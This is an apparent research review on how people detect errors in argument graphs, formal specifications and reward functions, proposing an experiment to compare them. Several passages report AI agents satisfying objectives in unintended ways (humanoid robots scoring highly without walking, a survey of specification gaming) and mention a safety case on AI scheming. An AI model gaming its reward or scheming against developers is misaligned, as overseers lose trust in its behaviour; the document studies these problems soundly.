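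An argument graph has no "until" or "always", and its arguments are ordinary sentences, so there is less notation to learn. But like a formal specification, it uses technical terms that look like everyday words. Students in the court case, for example, seemed to take "accepted" to mean "winning". Familiar subject matter may make this confusion worse. Siu and colleagues describe earlier work by Vinter, in which trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when a formal specification mentioned real things. Readers could easily do the same with arguments about insulin and property.

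### When software finds the conflict

A model checker is a program that does part of the search for errors. It tests whether a system can violate a requirement and, if so, produces a counterexample, a step-by-step run that ends in the violation. Suppose a car's brakes must respond within 100 milliseconds, and the specifications for the pedal sensor and the brake controller allow 60 milliseconds each. An engineer might approve both numbers separately, but a model checker could produce a run that takes 120 milliseconds.

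Raw counterexamples list the values of the system's variables at each step, and engineers find them hard to interpret. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) describe a tool that picks out the requirements, components and steps responsible for a conflict and explains them in structured English. They tested it at Bosch with 13 engineers who knew formal methods. Most found that the explanation helped them understand the conflict better and faster than the raw output did. In a separate survey of 41 Bosch engineers, many reported difficulty with formal notation and with finding inconsistencies but were still interested in using formal methods.

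This is more encouraging than the capture-the-flag results, but the evidence is weaker because the experiment had no control group and relied heavily on the engineers' own opinions. Siu's participants also preferred English text, but it didn't make them significantly more accurate. Even so, the Bosch engineers had an easier job, because the software had already found the conflict and they only needed to understand it.

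The same method could work for an argument graph if the designer wrote down some verdicts the graph must reach. For example, she could require that the diabetic may take the insulin under either ranking. If someone mislabelled D "property", a program would report that the graph fails this test when property ranks first, and it could highlight D's attack on C as the cause. But such tests can't reveal anything the designer left out of both the graph and the tests. Greenman and colleagues similarly warn that LTL tools can't expose a mistake shared by the system and the formula.

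Human review therefore remains useful alongside automated checks. *AuXSpec* (2026), which deals with formal specifications for programs, compares a human review of 300 problems with the errors found during attempts to prove things about them. The reviewers answered a set question about each part of a problem, and their review led to errors being confirmed in 21 problems. Review and proof tended to find different errors, and both found errors in only three of the 14 problems whose specifications had them. Nobody knows how many errors both methods missed, so these figures don't give a detection rate.

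### A visible formula and an odd flat

The largest experiments on readable models gave evidence against the idea that openness helps by itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with about 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a simple statistical model. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predicted prices. The model used two facts about each flat for some participants and eight for others. On ordinary flats, the predictions were the same in every group, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

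The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. This worked reasonably well for ordinary flats but gave an absurdly high price for an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula stayed closer to this price than people who couldn't. The result was the same in the second experiment, which scaled prices down to ordinary American levels.

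People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at predicting the model's output, but understanding the formula didn't help them notice its mistakes.

The third experiment found no such disadvantage. Its participants had priced every flat before they saw the model, so they had a chance to notice the bathrooms first. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues so suggested that the formula overloaded people with information and distracted them from the flat. Another possible cause was that the first two experiments asked people to guess the model's price before giving their own. Those who understood the formula guessed high and may then have stayed close to that guess.

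The fourth experiment tested these explanations with 800 people. Participants no longer guessed the model's price, and half were warned that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula still did worse than those who didn't, so guessing can't have been the whole cause. The warning moved both groups' estimates further from the inflated price, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

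This supports the idea that the formula drew attention away from the flat. But "overload" may be too strong a word, because everyone in the fourth experiment had the two-fact model, which is about as simple as a formula can be. Perhaps people also trusted the price more because they could see where it came from, and the warning overcame that trust.

The participants were pricing flats, not reviewing the formula, so the result applies most directly to someone who uses an argument graph while deciding individual cases. An official who reads a tidy set of arguments about life and property might pay less attention to something unusual about the patient. It would make sense to have her write down her own view of the case before she sees the graph.

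The readable formula hindered people who only wanted to use the model, but it helped the researchers find cases where the model would fail. They noticed that it gave bathrooms a large weight, and used this to design flats that the model would misprice. They say this would have been much harder with a black box.

### Can reviewers learn to look for failures?

In principle, rejecting a specification should be easier than approving it, because one losing plan shows that it is faulty, while approval requires confidence that no such plan exists. But people often seem to approve a specification once they find a case that goes well. The strongest evidence for this comes from the 2023 capture-the-flag study. Siu and colleagues found weaker evidence when they reanalysed Greenman's data, in which people had the most trouble with sequences that violated a formula.

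Some of Greenman's students also said one formula meant that a red light would blink forever, but a light that never came on would satisfy it too. Greenman and colleagues think this suggests a kind of confirmation bias. They say the students might have avoided the error if the question had asked for one sequence that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't.

One objection is that nobody had trained these reviewers to find faults. Siu and colleagues suggest learning from auditors, quality inspectors and lawyers, whose job is to look for ways people break rules. Courses in logic may not be enough. In Vinter's research, short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly, and years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) turns the known LTL misconceptions into teaching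 material. This should help with words like "until", but a person can know exactly what a rule means and still not think of the case where it fails.

Changing the question reviewers are asked may help more. One of Hurley's participants imagined that the robot was suicidal and trying to get caught and, if it couldn't get caught, checked whether it could still fail to reach the goal in time. An operator could similarly ask every reviewer of an argument graph to describe, before approving it, the person it would treat worst. Hurley's experiment didn't test this, because it asked participants for an example of a failure only if they had already decided to reject the specification.

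The MIT Media Lab reports a study in which 210 people judged whether statements were logically valid. They were better at recognising flawed statements with an AI system that prompted them to explain the reasoning themselves than with one that supplied explanations. The statements weren't specifications, but a review tool could easily ask "What would have to be true for this attack to fail?" instead of explaining why it fails.

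Software could also suggest which cases to check. Hurley and colleagues propose showing reviewers plans that only just satisfy a specification. STL makes this possible because it measures the margin by which a plan meets a requirement. If the robot must stay more than one square from red, a plan that keeps it 1.1 squares away is a better test than one that keeps it ten away. In an argument graph, the closest equivalent would be a case where changing one fact or label reverses the verdict.

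Language models can also do some of the searching for errors, if someone checks the results. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026), models that looked for errors in 405 machine-written specifications were right 64% of the time and raised too many false alarms. The paper recommends using them to flag specifications for people to examine, not to make the final decision.

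The warning about bathrooms has the best experimental support of these remedies, but it depended on researchers who already knew which flats were unusual. A program could find many unusual cases by comparing each new case with those the designers had tested. For instance, it might flag a diabetic who lives a day's travel from the nearest pharmacy.

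## How are errors in reward functions found, and how often are they missed?

Many hand-written reward functions are as short and readable as the formula used to price New York flats, so an argument graph isn't automatically more legible than a reward function. Learned reward models are the only ones in which people have to find errors by means other than reading.

### Four numbers that experts got wrong

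In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants set just four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose a learning algorithm, and they had an hour in which they could train agents and check the results.

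Of the submitted reward functions, 83% encoded the task correctly when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners. So after testing their four-number specifications, 53% of these experts submitted one that was wrong in at least some layouts.

One participant reasoned that it's best to be neither hungry nor thirsty (1), worst to be both (−1), and better to be only hungry (0.3) than only thirsty (−0.35). Each judgement sounds sensible, but an agent that maximises its total reward under these numbers stays at the water and drinks forever. Drinking earns about 0.3 a step, and a rough calculation suggests that going for food earns less. If the food is nine steps away and the agent gets there without becoming thirsty, eats ten times and walks back thirsty, it earns 3.7 points in 28 steps, or about 0.13 a step. Most trips would earn even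 less, because the agent would become thirsty before it arrived.

Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the experts set rewards by judging how good each situation was on its own. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Someone who checks an argument graph one label at a time can make the same mistake, because a mislabelled D looks harmless until she works out how it affects A.

Most designers rely on testing to catch such mistakes. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. But test results depend on the learning algorithm as well as the reward function, so a good function can fail because the algorithm learned badly. One participant tried a reward function, then dropped it for another. With the same standard algorithm, the dropped function later scored about 138,000 and its replacement about 1,000.

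Booth and colleagues say that 15 of the 22 participants they could assess (68%) had overfitted their reward functions in this sense. This may overstate the problem, because they counted anyone who had tried a function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms, even if the final choice worked well with the algorithm the participant had picked. Their computer experiments are more convincing. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents did with them, then ranked them again after changing only how much the algorithm discounted later rewards. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12.

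This confusion can arise when a graph is used to train an agent through numerical rewards, as AJAR's graphs are, but not when the decision comes directly from the graph, because a program can compute that decision without training anything.

### Would the car rather crash or stay parked?

Reviewers can also find errors in a written reward function by hand. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving. For nine of these, they could estimate the total reward in two imaginary cases, one where the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one where it stays parked. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total.

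It's easy to accidentally write a reward function that scores a crash above staying parked. Suppose a function gives 1 point for every ten metres of progress and subtracts 20 for a collision. A car that crashes halfway through a one-kilometre trip gets 50 − 20 = 30 points, while a parked car gets 0. Raising the penalty to 150 corrects the order, because the crash then scores −100.

But the designer also has to consider how much risk the function tolerates. If a share p of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash, driving and staying parked are equally good when

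total for parking = p · (total for success) + (1 − p) · (total for crash).

With the higher penalty, this is 0 = 100p − 100(1 − p), so p = 0.5. Driving still scores higher than parking if the car crashes on 49% of its trips. For parking to score higher whenever more than one trip in a thousand ends in a crash, the penalty would have to be about 100,000 points. A reviewer who read "150 points for a collision" next to "1 point for ten metres" could easily think the penalty was strict.

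By this test, all nine published reward functions would allow more crashes than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. The strictest would allow about 2,000 times as many. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

A designer might deliberately keep the penalty small, since an agent that still drives badly may respond to a huge one by refusing to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest raising the penalty to its true value as the agent improves. They also suggest starting with an agent that already drives reasonably well.

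The people who wrote these reward functions missed the flaws, and the functions were published in respected journals and conferences. All eight research teams that described their design process had used trial and error. That probably removed the spectacular faults, and Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes. But when a car usually reaches its destination, its designers have little reason to check whether the reward function scores a crash higher than staying at home.

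Outside readers would have had trouble running the check, because only one of the ten publications that Knox and colleagues studied most closely gave the complete reward function, the discounting, the time step and the conditions for ending a trip. Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers for the missing details.

Other checks are for more ordinary mistakes. In 13 of the 19 publications, the reward function scored how the car drove as well as the results, for example by penalising lane changes, which discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. Another check is for things the function leaves out, such as passengers' comfort.

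### High scores for a robot that doesn't walk

Language models can now write reward functions and revise them by trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark that compares methods for doing this. In the main experiments, Claude Opus 5 wrote eight reward functions as short programs, and software trained an agent with each. The model then used the results to write new versions, for five rounds in all. It never saw the reference reward, the reward function that the creators of each simulated environment supply.

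Two of the paper's authors watched video clips of the trained robots and rated how fully each completed its task. For most tasks, they also rated how natural the behaviour looked. One set of tasks, HumanoidBench, requires a humanoid robot to walk or crawl. Nine of 67 learned policies earned at least 75% of the reference reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, with some robots flailing their limbs.

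The researchers then wrote two simple policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned a comparable reference reward. So the fault was also in the reference reward, which people had written and anyone could read, and not just in the functions the language model had written or in strange habits the robots had picked up in training. For walking, the reference reward favours standing upright, moving forward at about one metre per second and using little effort. A reviewer could agree with every term, because people do all of those things when they walk.

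The raters' judgements of whether the robot had completed its task matched the benchmark scores much better for some tasks than for others.

| Tasks | What the robot does | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta-World | An arm opens drawers, presses buttons and moves objects | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | Simple bodies hop, swim, balance or reach | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
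| Assistax | An arm feeds, washes or scratches a patient | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | A humanoid walks or crawls | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

These figures are rough because there were only two raters, both of them authors. The raters agreed well about completion (0.83) but less well about naturalness (0.54). The result for the humanoids doesn't depend on fine distinctions, though, since 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible.

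A low correlation between scores and raters' judgments doesn't show which is wrong. With the humanoids, the reference reward seems to have been too high. With the patients, the raters were probably too generous, because they often couldn't see whether the tool was touching its target. One robot that was supposed to scratch an itch scored well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's simulated arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. That would cause severe pain, but a viewer can't see force in a video. Reading the reference reward might not have revealed the problem either. It already contained terms for contact force, so a reviewer with a checklist would have marked force as covered. A separate measure of what patients prefer gave the robot a poor score.

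Watching behaviour therefore finds errors that survive reading, but it works only when the harm is visible or somebody measures it.

### Choosing which roads to test

Designers usually test the situations they have already thought about, which are the ones the reward function is most likely to handle well. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that suggests other situations to test. It builds on *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017), which treats a written reward function as evidence about what its designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations she had in mind.

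Suppose a designer has chosen weights w for things like speed, lane position and distance from other cars, after looking at a few roads. The program considers many other sets of weights w* that might express what she really wants. It assumes that

probability of choosing w, if she really wants w* ∝ exp(β · value, according to w*, of the driving that w produces on those roads),

where β measures how good she is at choosing. Many different w* will fit her choice about equally well, because they would approve of the same driving on the roads she looked at. The program then searches for a new road where her answer would do most to tell these possibilities apart. She watches the car drive there and revises the weights if she doesn't like what she sees.

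He and Dragan tested this with 14 robotics experts from their own institution on a simplified lane-merging task. They counted collisions, driving off the road and five other faults on roads the experts hadn't seen. Reward functions designed with the program's suggestions led to fewer faults on average than those designed with random roads or the most crowded ones. The experts' earlier designs had often already dealt with the difficulties of crowded roads. In one of the program's examples, a road with only two other cars on it led to a crash.

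The program also found problems that the list of faults missed. On some roads the car narrowly avoided a collision, and the experts rated these near-misses poorly even though they broke none of the seven rules. This suggests that a fixed list of tests is too narrow, although the evidence comes from a small group and a toy version of driving.

Some errors come from the designer's false beliefs about the world. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) describe an agent that can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor has mixed up the switches, so the reward function she writes to keep the agent safe makes it press the wrong one. Any function that made it press the right switch would look like a mistake to her. They conclude that there may be no single "true" reward function that is right both in her picture of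 the task and in reality, which is a problem for methods such as inverse reward design that look for one. They propose that the agent work out which outcomes she expects and ask her about them.

A reviewer who shares the supervisor's belief could read her reward function and find nothing wrong, but a single trial run would expose the error. An argument graph might make the error easier to find if the designer wrote down "this switch leads to the safe state" as a factual argument, because an engineer who knew the wiring could then attack it. But people seldom write down beliefs they take for granted.

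### Comparing the reward function with a person's choices

Knox and colleagues' crash test compares how a reward function and a person would order two outcomes. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this idea into a score. A person compares pairs of outcomes, the software works out which of each pair the reward function prefers, and the score depends on how often they agree. If there are no ties, it is

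(pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / total pairs,

which runs from −1 to 1. They call it the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

In their example, a reward function gives 10 points for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option, driving with a 10% chance of crashing, is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average, so the function ranks it above staying parked. A sensible person would not. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs of options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. That seems fairly high, even though the one disagreement is about whether to risk a crash. The coefficient counts every pair equally, so a designer also needs to check which pairs the rankings disagree on.

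The researchers tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, using the same kind of food-and-water task as Booth and colleagues. Participants had to choose which of two reward functions better matched an expert's preferences. When they had only the functions, the expert's ranking of 12 runs and videos of those runs, 65% of their choices were the function that trained better agents, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They were right 93% of the time when they also had the coefficient, and 95% when they had both the coefficient and a chart of the disagreements. One participant complained that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

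In principle, participants could have calculated the coefficient from the information they already had, so the gain came from letting software do it. The experiment favors the method a little, because the "expert's" ranking came from the task's true score, while a real expert's ranking takes time and may contain mistakes.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then gave 11 other practitioners a harder task, setting eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft landing. All of them could see the total reward of each run and check it against an expert's choices, but only six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained with those six participants' reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The size of the difference is very uncertain because the groups were tiny and results varied a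 lot within each. Participants who saw the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

### When nobody can read the reward

These comparisons use only the totals that a reward function assigns, so nobody has to understand how the function works. They can also be made with a learned reward model, which produces totals too. If people compare pairs of chatbot answers that were not in the model's training data, the same coefficient will show how often the model's rankings differ from theirs, and engineers can read the pairs where they differ.

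This works only on comparisons that somebody has thought to make. Muslimani and colleagues also use a smooth version of the coefficient to train reward models. They prove that, with error-free comparisons and a flexible enough model, this training favours exactly those reward functions that match all the recorded comparisons. But two functions can rank every recorded pair the same way and still rank other pairs differently. If all the recorded drives took place in dry weather, the model could match every comparison and still reward speeding on ice. The designer also needs fresh comparisons for testing, since a model should be expected to do well on the ones it was trained on.

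Using a neural network as the judge creates a further problem. Some of the methods in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* replace the benchmark's score with Claude Opus 5's ratings of still frames from each robot's run. The researchers compared these ratings with the benchmark scores. For robots that did badly, the model was about as close to the scores as the human raters were. For robots that scored highly, its average error nearly doubled, to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human raters' error stayed near 0.23. A method that relies on this judge therefore gets its least accurate feedback when its robots already perform well.

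The researchers found this error by comparing the model's ratings with an independent measurement, not by inspecting the network's internals. Because people had looked at the same clips, the researchers also discovered that the model had scored some in which the camera angle hid the outcome. Asking raters how sure they were would have been a poor substitute for these checks. The human raters' low-confidence judgements were no less accurate than their medium-confidence ones, so checking only the doubtful judgements would have missed many mistakes.

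These results don't give a general detection rate for reward functions, because nobody knows how many errors the tests missed. They do show that engineers can find errors in an opaque reward model without reading it, by watching agents trained with it, searching for situations where it fails and comparing its preferences with people's.

They can do all of this with an argument-based agent as well, so a graph adds a benefit only if it helps people find errors that such tests would miss. The mislabelled D in the insulin case is plausibly one such error, because a reader could catch it without imagining a household that puts property first.

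## Has anyone compared the two directly, and what would a fair test look like?

Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers find more errors in an argument graph than in a reward function. Six searches of the preprint server arXiv and one general web search on 5 December 2026 found no experiment in which people looked for errors in both kinds of specification for the same task. The searches did not cover PubMed or news sites, so they could have missed a medical study.

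The gap is less surprising given how little evidence there is on either format alone. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, surveyed 20 papers that propose putting safety arguments (written cases that a system is safe enough to use) into formal notation. None had substantial evidence of a benefit, so he sketched experiments that could test for one. For reward functions, *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) reported that there was no comprehensive way to assess how well people understand them.

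The published rates can't substitute for a direct comparison because they measure different things. In the food-and-water task, 53% of experts submitted a faulty reward function, having failed to find their own errors. The 28% of readers who noticed omissions in moral explanations were checking someone else's work. The 45% from the capture-the-flag study includes correct approvals of valid specifications, so it isn't a detection rate. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants in Greenman's study scored higher partly because they had two answers to choose from instead of three, and partly because of who they were.

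Rates can also vary within a single project. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of AI agents and caught 12% of their errors in two experiments and 26% in a third. These figures are weak evidence of how many errors the person would have missed working alone, because other members of the team may have caught some first.

### One behaviour, three encodings

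A fair test of specifications could follow the experiments on New York flats, in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues kept the model's predictions the same and changed only how they presented the model. The test would encode one intended behaviour in three ways and check that the clean versions make the same decisions.

Suppose that in an emergency a household robot can either take a neighbour's insulin or call an ambulance. It should take the insulin only if a pharmacy can replace it and the neighbour has another dose for today. The argument graph keeps arguments A to D from the insulin case and ranks property above life. C applies only when replacement is possible, and D only when the user is poor. A new argument F, "this is the neighbour's last dose for today", promotes life and attacks A. The robot takes the insulin if A is accepted and otherwise calls the ambulance.

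The reward code gives 0 points for the ambulance and 10 for taking the insulin, minus 20 if nobody can replace it and another 20 if it is the last dose. The third version is a reward model trained on people's choices between the two actions. Three yes/no facts (replaceable or not, poor or not, last dose or not) give eight cases, and all three versions should get all eight right.

The researchers then plant errors that cause the same wrong decisions in every format:

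| Planted error | Argument graph | Reward code | Learned model's training data | Wrong decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong label | D labelled "property" | Extra 20-point penalty if the user is poor | Raters favour the ambulance for poor users | 1 of 8 |
| Missing attack | C no longer attacks B | Replacement doesn't cancel the property penalty | Raters always favour the ambulance | 2 of 8 |
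| Wrong ranking | Life above property | Penalty for irreplaceable insulin cut from 20 to 5 | Raters ignore whether anyone can replace the insulin | 2 of 8 |
| Omitted consideration | F left out | No penalty for the last dose | Raters never learn that it is the last dose | 2 of 8 |

A real test would need more facts, since a reviewer could work through eight cases by hand. Ten yes/no facts would produce 1,024 cases.

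Matching errors by their effect makes more sense than matching them by the size of the edit. *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement* (2024) changed one sign in a reward function, turning a collision penalty into a reward. One AI reviewer found the error, but another only adjusted the weights, even after a prompt told it that the code contained errors. Learned rewards can be just as sensitive. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) showed that small, specially constructed biases in human behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the reward inferred from it, though it also found reasonable assumptions that limit those errors.

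The learned model will be the hardest to match. A network trained on altered choices may not make exactly the wrong decisions the researchers want, so they would have to test it on every case and retrain it if necessary. Hiding a fact from the raters is a realistic way to plant an omission, though. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a theoretical example in which a person rating code overlooks a security flaw, and the reward inferred from the ratings can favour such flaws.

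Reviewers also need to know what the robot is supposed to do. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, point out that a study of whether people detect unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness, and the same goes for values. A written brief could give the standard for labels and rankings, but if it mentioned the neighbour's last dose, reviewers could find that omission with just a checklist. The researchers could leave the last dose out of the brief and ask a separate group beforehand whether the robot should ever take a last dose. They should plant the omission only if nearly everyone in that group says no.

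### Time, clips and software

Each reviewer should work with only one format, since someone who finds the missing penalty in the code will know what to look for in the graph. Tutorials and review time should be equally long for both formats. The groups should include programmers and people who have never written a reward function, because programmers may find the code easier than the graph. Graydon makes a similar point about formal safety arguments, whose readers may include managers and mechanical engineers who never studied logic. He recommends recording each reader's background and measuring reading speed and comprehension.

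Half the reviewers in each format would also see clips of the robot at work. They could all watch the same clips, since the errors cause the same wrong decisions in every format. A further group should see the brief and the clips but no specification, to show which errors people can find without one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a similar baseline, in which 252 participants priced flats without a model.

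Half the reviewers with clips and half of those without would get software. For the test to be fair, each format needs the best tools available for it. The software for the graph would show which labels and attacks the verdict depends on. The software for both kinds of reward would search for surprising cases and compare the totals with a person's choices. Reviewers of the learned model who get neither clips nor software should at least be able to enter a case and see the scores, or they would have only a list of weights.

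AI reviewers could also help with the graphs. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) converts safety arguments from diagrams into structured prose and uses language models to check them for faults such as circular reasoning. But *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) says that most earlier work on checking the logic of such arguments focuses on fallacies, and that newer methods based on language models have limited coverage and still rely on human judgement.

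Graydon gives an example of an error that a purely formal check can't find. From the premises that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank, a program correctly derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river. A person sees at once that the word "bank" has changed meaning.

### Why the share of errors found can mislead

A reviewer can find every error by objecting to everything. Some of the specifications must therefore be clean, so that the researchers can count false alarms as well as hits. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, combines the two:

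d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) = 0. A d′ of 0 means a reviewer can't tell faulty specifications from clean ones, and higher values mean she can tell them apart better.

Suppose the graph's reviewers object to 45% of faulty specifications and 20% of clean ones, while the code's reviewers object to 70% and 50%.

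| Reviewers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graph | 0.45 | 0.20 | −0.13 − (−0.84) ≈ 0.72 |
| Code | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.52 − 0 = 0.52 |

Reviewers of the code find more errors but are worse at telling faulty specifications from clean ones. If reviewers of the graph objected just as readily, with a false-alarm rate of 50%, they would find about 76% of the errors under the theory's standard bell-curve assumptions.

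*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this distinction can matter. Five AI models checked restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. Some recommendations came with no account of how an assistant had checked them, and others came with accounts of varying detail. When the customer reviews weren't labelled with the restaurant they described, the models' accuracy fell from 80% with no account to 70% with a very detailed one. The drop came from a greater tendency to flag errors rather than a loss of ability to detect them, as d′ went from 2.42 to 2.66. The models caught nearly every error throughout, while their false alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. The evidence against each faulty recommendation was always in view, so the experiment doesn't show how well the models would find a hidden error, and it included no human reviewers.

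The format with the higher d′ may still be the worse choice, because a missed error may do more harm than a false alarm. If half of 1,000 specifications are faulty, reviewers of the code in the invented example miss 125 fewer errors than reviewers of the graph but raise 150 more false alarms. They do less harm overall if a missed error is more than 1.2 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 5% of the specifications are faulty, they miss 12 or 13 fewer errors and raise 285 more false alarms, so a missed error would have to be about 23 times as harmful. Reviewers in the test should know roughly how many specifications are faulty, because that affects how suspicious they should be.

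Objecting to a faulty specification for the wrong reason shouldn't count as a full hit. Chen and colleagues checked for this and found that 98% of hits named the requirement that the recommendation actually broke. In a fair test, researchers could ask readers of all three formats for a case that the specification gets wrong. They could also ask readers of the graph and the code to mark the fault, but this wouldn't work for the learned model, which has no lines to point to.

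Finally, reviewers should try to repair the faults they found, and the researchers should run each repaired specification on every case, including those it got right before, because a repair may make other cases worse. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people corrected a robot's faulty learned reward by guiding its arm through the task. Their corrections improved the reward on average only when the robot explained which features it was unsure about. But their demonstrations then became less consistent on the features it hadn't flagged, perhaps because people paid less attention to those features.

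### How many judgements would it take?

Suppose the researchers want to tell a detection rate of 45% from one of 60%. They accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. The usual formula for the number of judgements in each group is

n = [1.96 · √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ = 0.45, p₂ = 0.60 and p is their average. This gives about 173 independent judgements of faulty specifications per group. If half the specifications are clean, each group needs about 346 judgements in all.

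Several judgements by one person aren't independent, because a careful reviewer tends to be careful every time. If each person judges m faulty specifications and the correlation between their judgements is ρ, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten specifications per person and a correlation of 0.1, the 173 judgements per group become 329, which requires 33 people per group. The test also needs many different planted errors, or its results may depend on how easy or difficult a few of them are to spot.

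Comparing d′ can take far more data. By a standard approximation, distinguishing a d′ of 0.72 from one of 0.52 would take about 1,500 judgements of faulty specifications and 1,500 of clean ones in each group. Detecting a difference of 0.5 would take about 220 of each. A small experiment that found no difference would therefore be weak evidence that there is none.

### What would count for or against the reply?

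If the reply to the relocation objection is right, the graph's reviewers will do better. Before the test, the researchers should state the smallest advantage that would justify the extra work of building a graph.

| Result | What it would mean for the reply |
| --- | --- |
| Graph readers have a higher d′ and make more correct repairs, even when everyone has clips and software | Strong support |
| They do better than reviewers of the learned model but no better than readers of the code | Readability helps, but a short reward function provides it too |
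| Their advantage disappears when everyone has clips and software | Testing already finds what the graph would reveal |
| They have more hits and more false alarms but the same d′ | The graph makes people more suspicious, not more discerning |
| A large test rules out an advantage worth having | The reply fails as a claim about finding errors |

The results may well differ by type of error. If graphs did better for wrong labels but not for omitted considerations, that would support the narrower claim that graphs help people check what the designers wrote down.

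Even the best result would not tell us how many errors each format contains to begin with, which is one term of the errors-left formula. The researchers plant the same number of errors in each format, so the test can estimate only how many errors reviewers find and repair.

### Errors that nobody planted

Researchers can plant only the errors they think of, and they decide how many of each type to include. If they plant mostly wrong labels, which a graph displays, the graph will look good. Natural errors may be of other kinds. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects cases of AI systems satisfying an objective in unintended ways, traces many of them to how the objective interacts with the environment, the available actions or what the system can observe. In such cases, a reviewer could approve every line of the reward function because the fault isn't in any one line.

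A second experiment should therefore give teams equal time to write the specification from scratch in each format, and then have other people review it. The researchers could count wrong decisions before and after the review. The count would include the errors each format starts with, but only in cases the researchers thought to test.

Without an answer key, it is much harder to tell how many errors reviewers missed. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two reviewers look for bad reasoning in real safety arguments. In a nine-page argument graph about flying aircraft closer together, one reviewer found 15 faults and the other 18. Together they found 29 different faults, only four of which both had spotted. In a written case for storing nuclear waste, one reviewer found nothing and the other reported three faults, one of which they later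 agreed was sound reasoning.

The overlap can give a rough estimate of the total. If the reviewers of the aircraft graph worked independently and every fault was equally easy to find, the graph had about

15 × 18 / 4 ≈ 68

faults, and together they found fewer than half. This is probably unreliable, because one reviewer stopped marking an error that kept recurring, which reduced the overlap and raised the estimate. A blind spot that both reviewers shared would have the opposite effect.

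Dividing the work between reviewers lets them examine more of the argument but rules out this check. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers examined a developer's argument that its AI is unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers' wishes. Two of them went through every element of the argument, each taking a separate branch, and then criticised each other's work. They found poorly defined terms, missing justifications and unanswered objections. But the second reader of each branch had already seen the first reader's findings, so we can't use their agreement to estimate how many flaws both missed.

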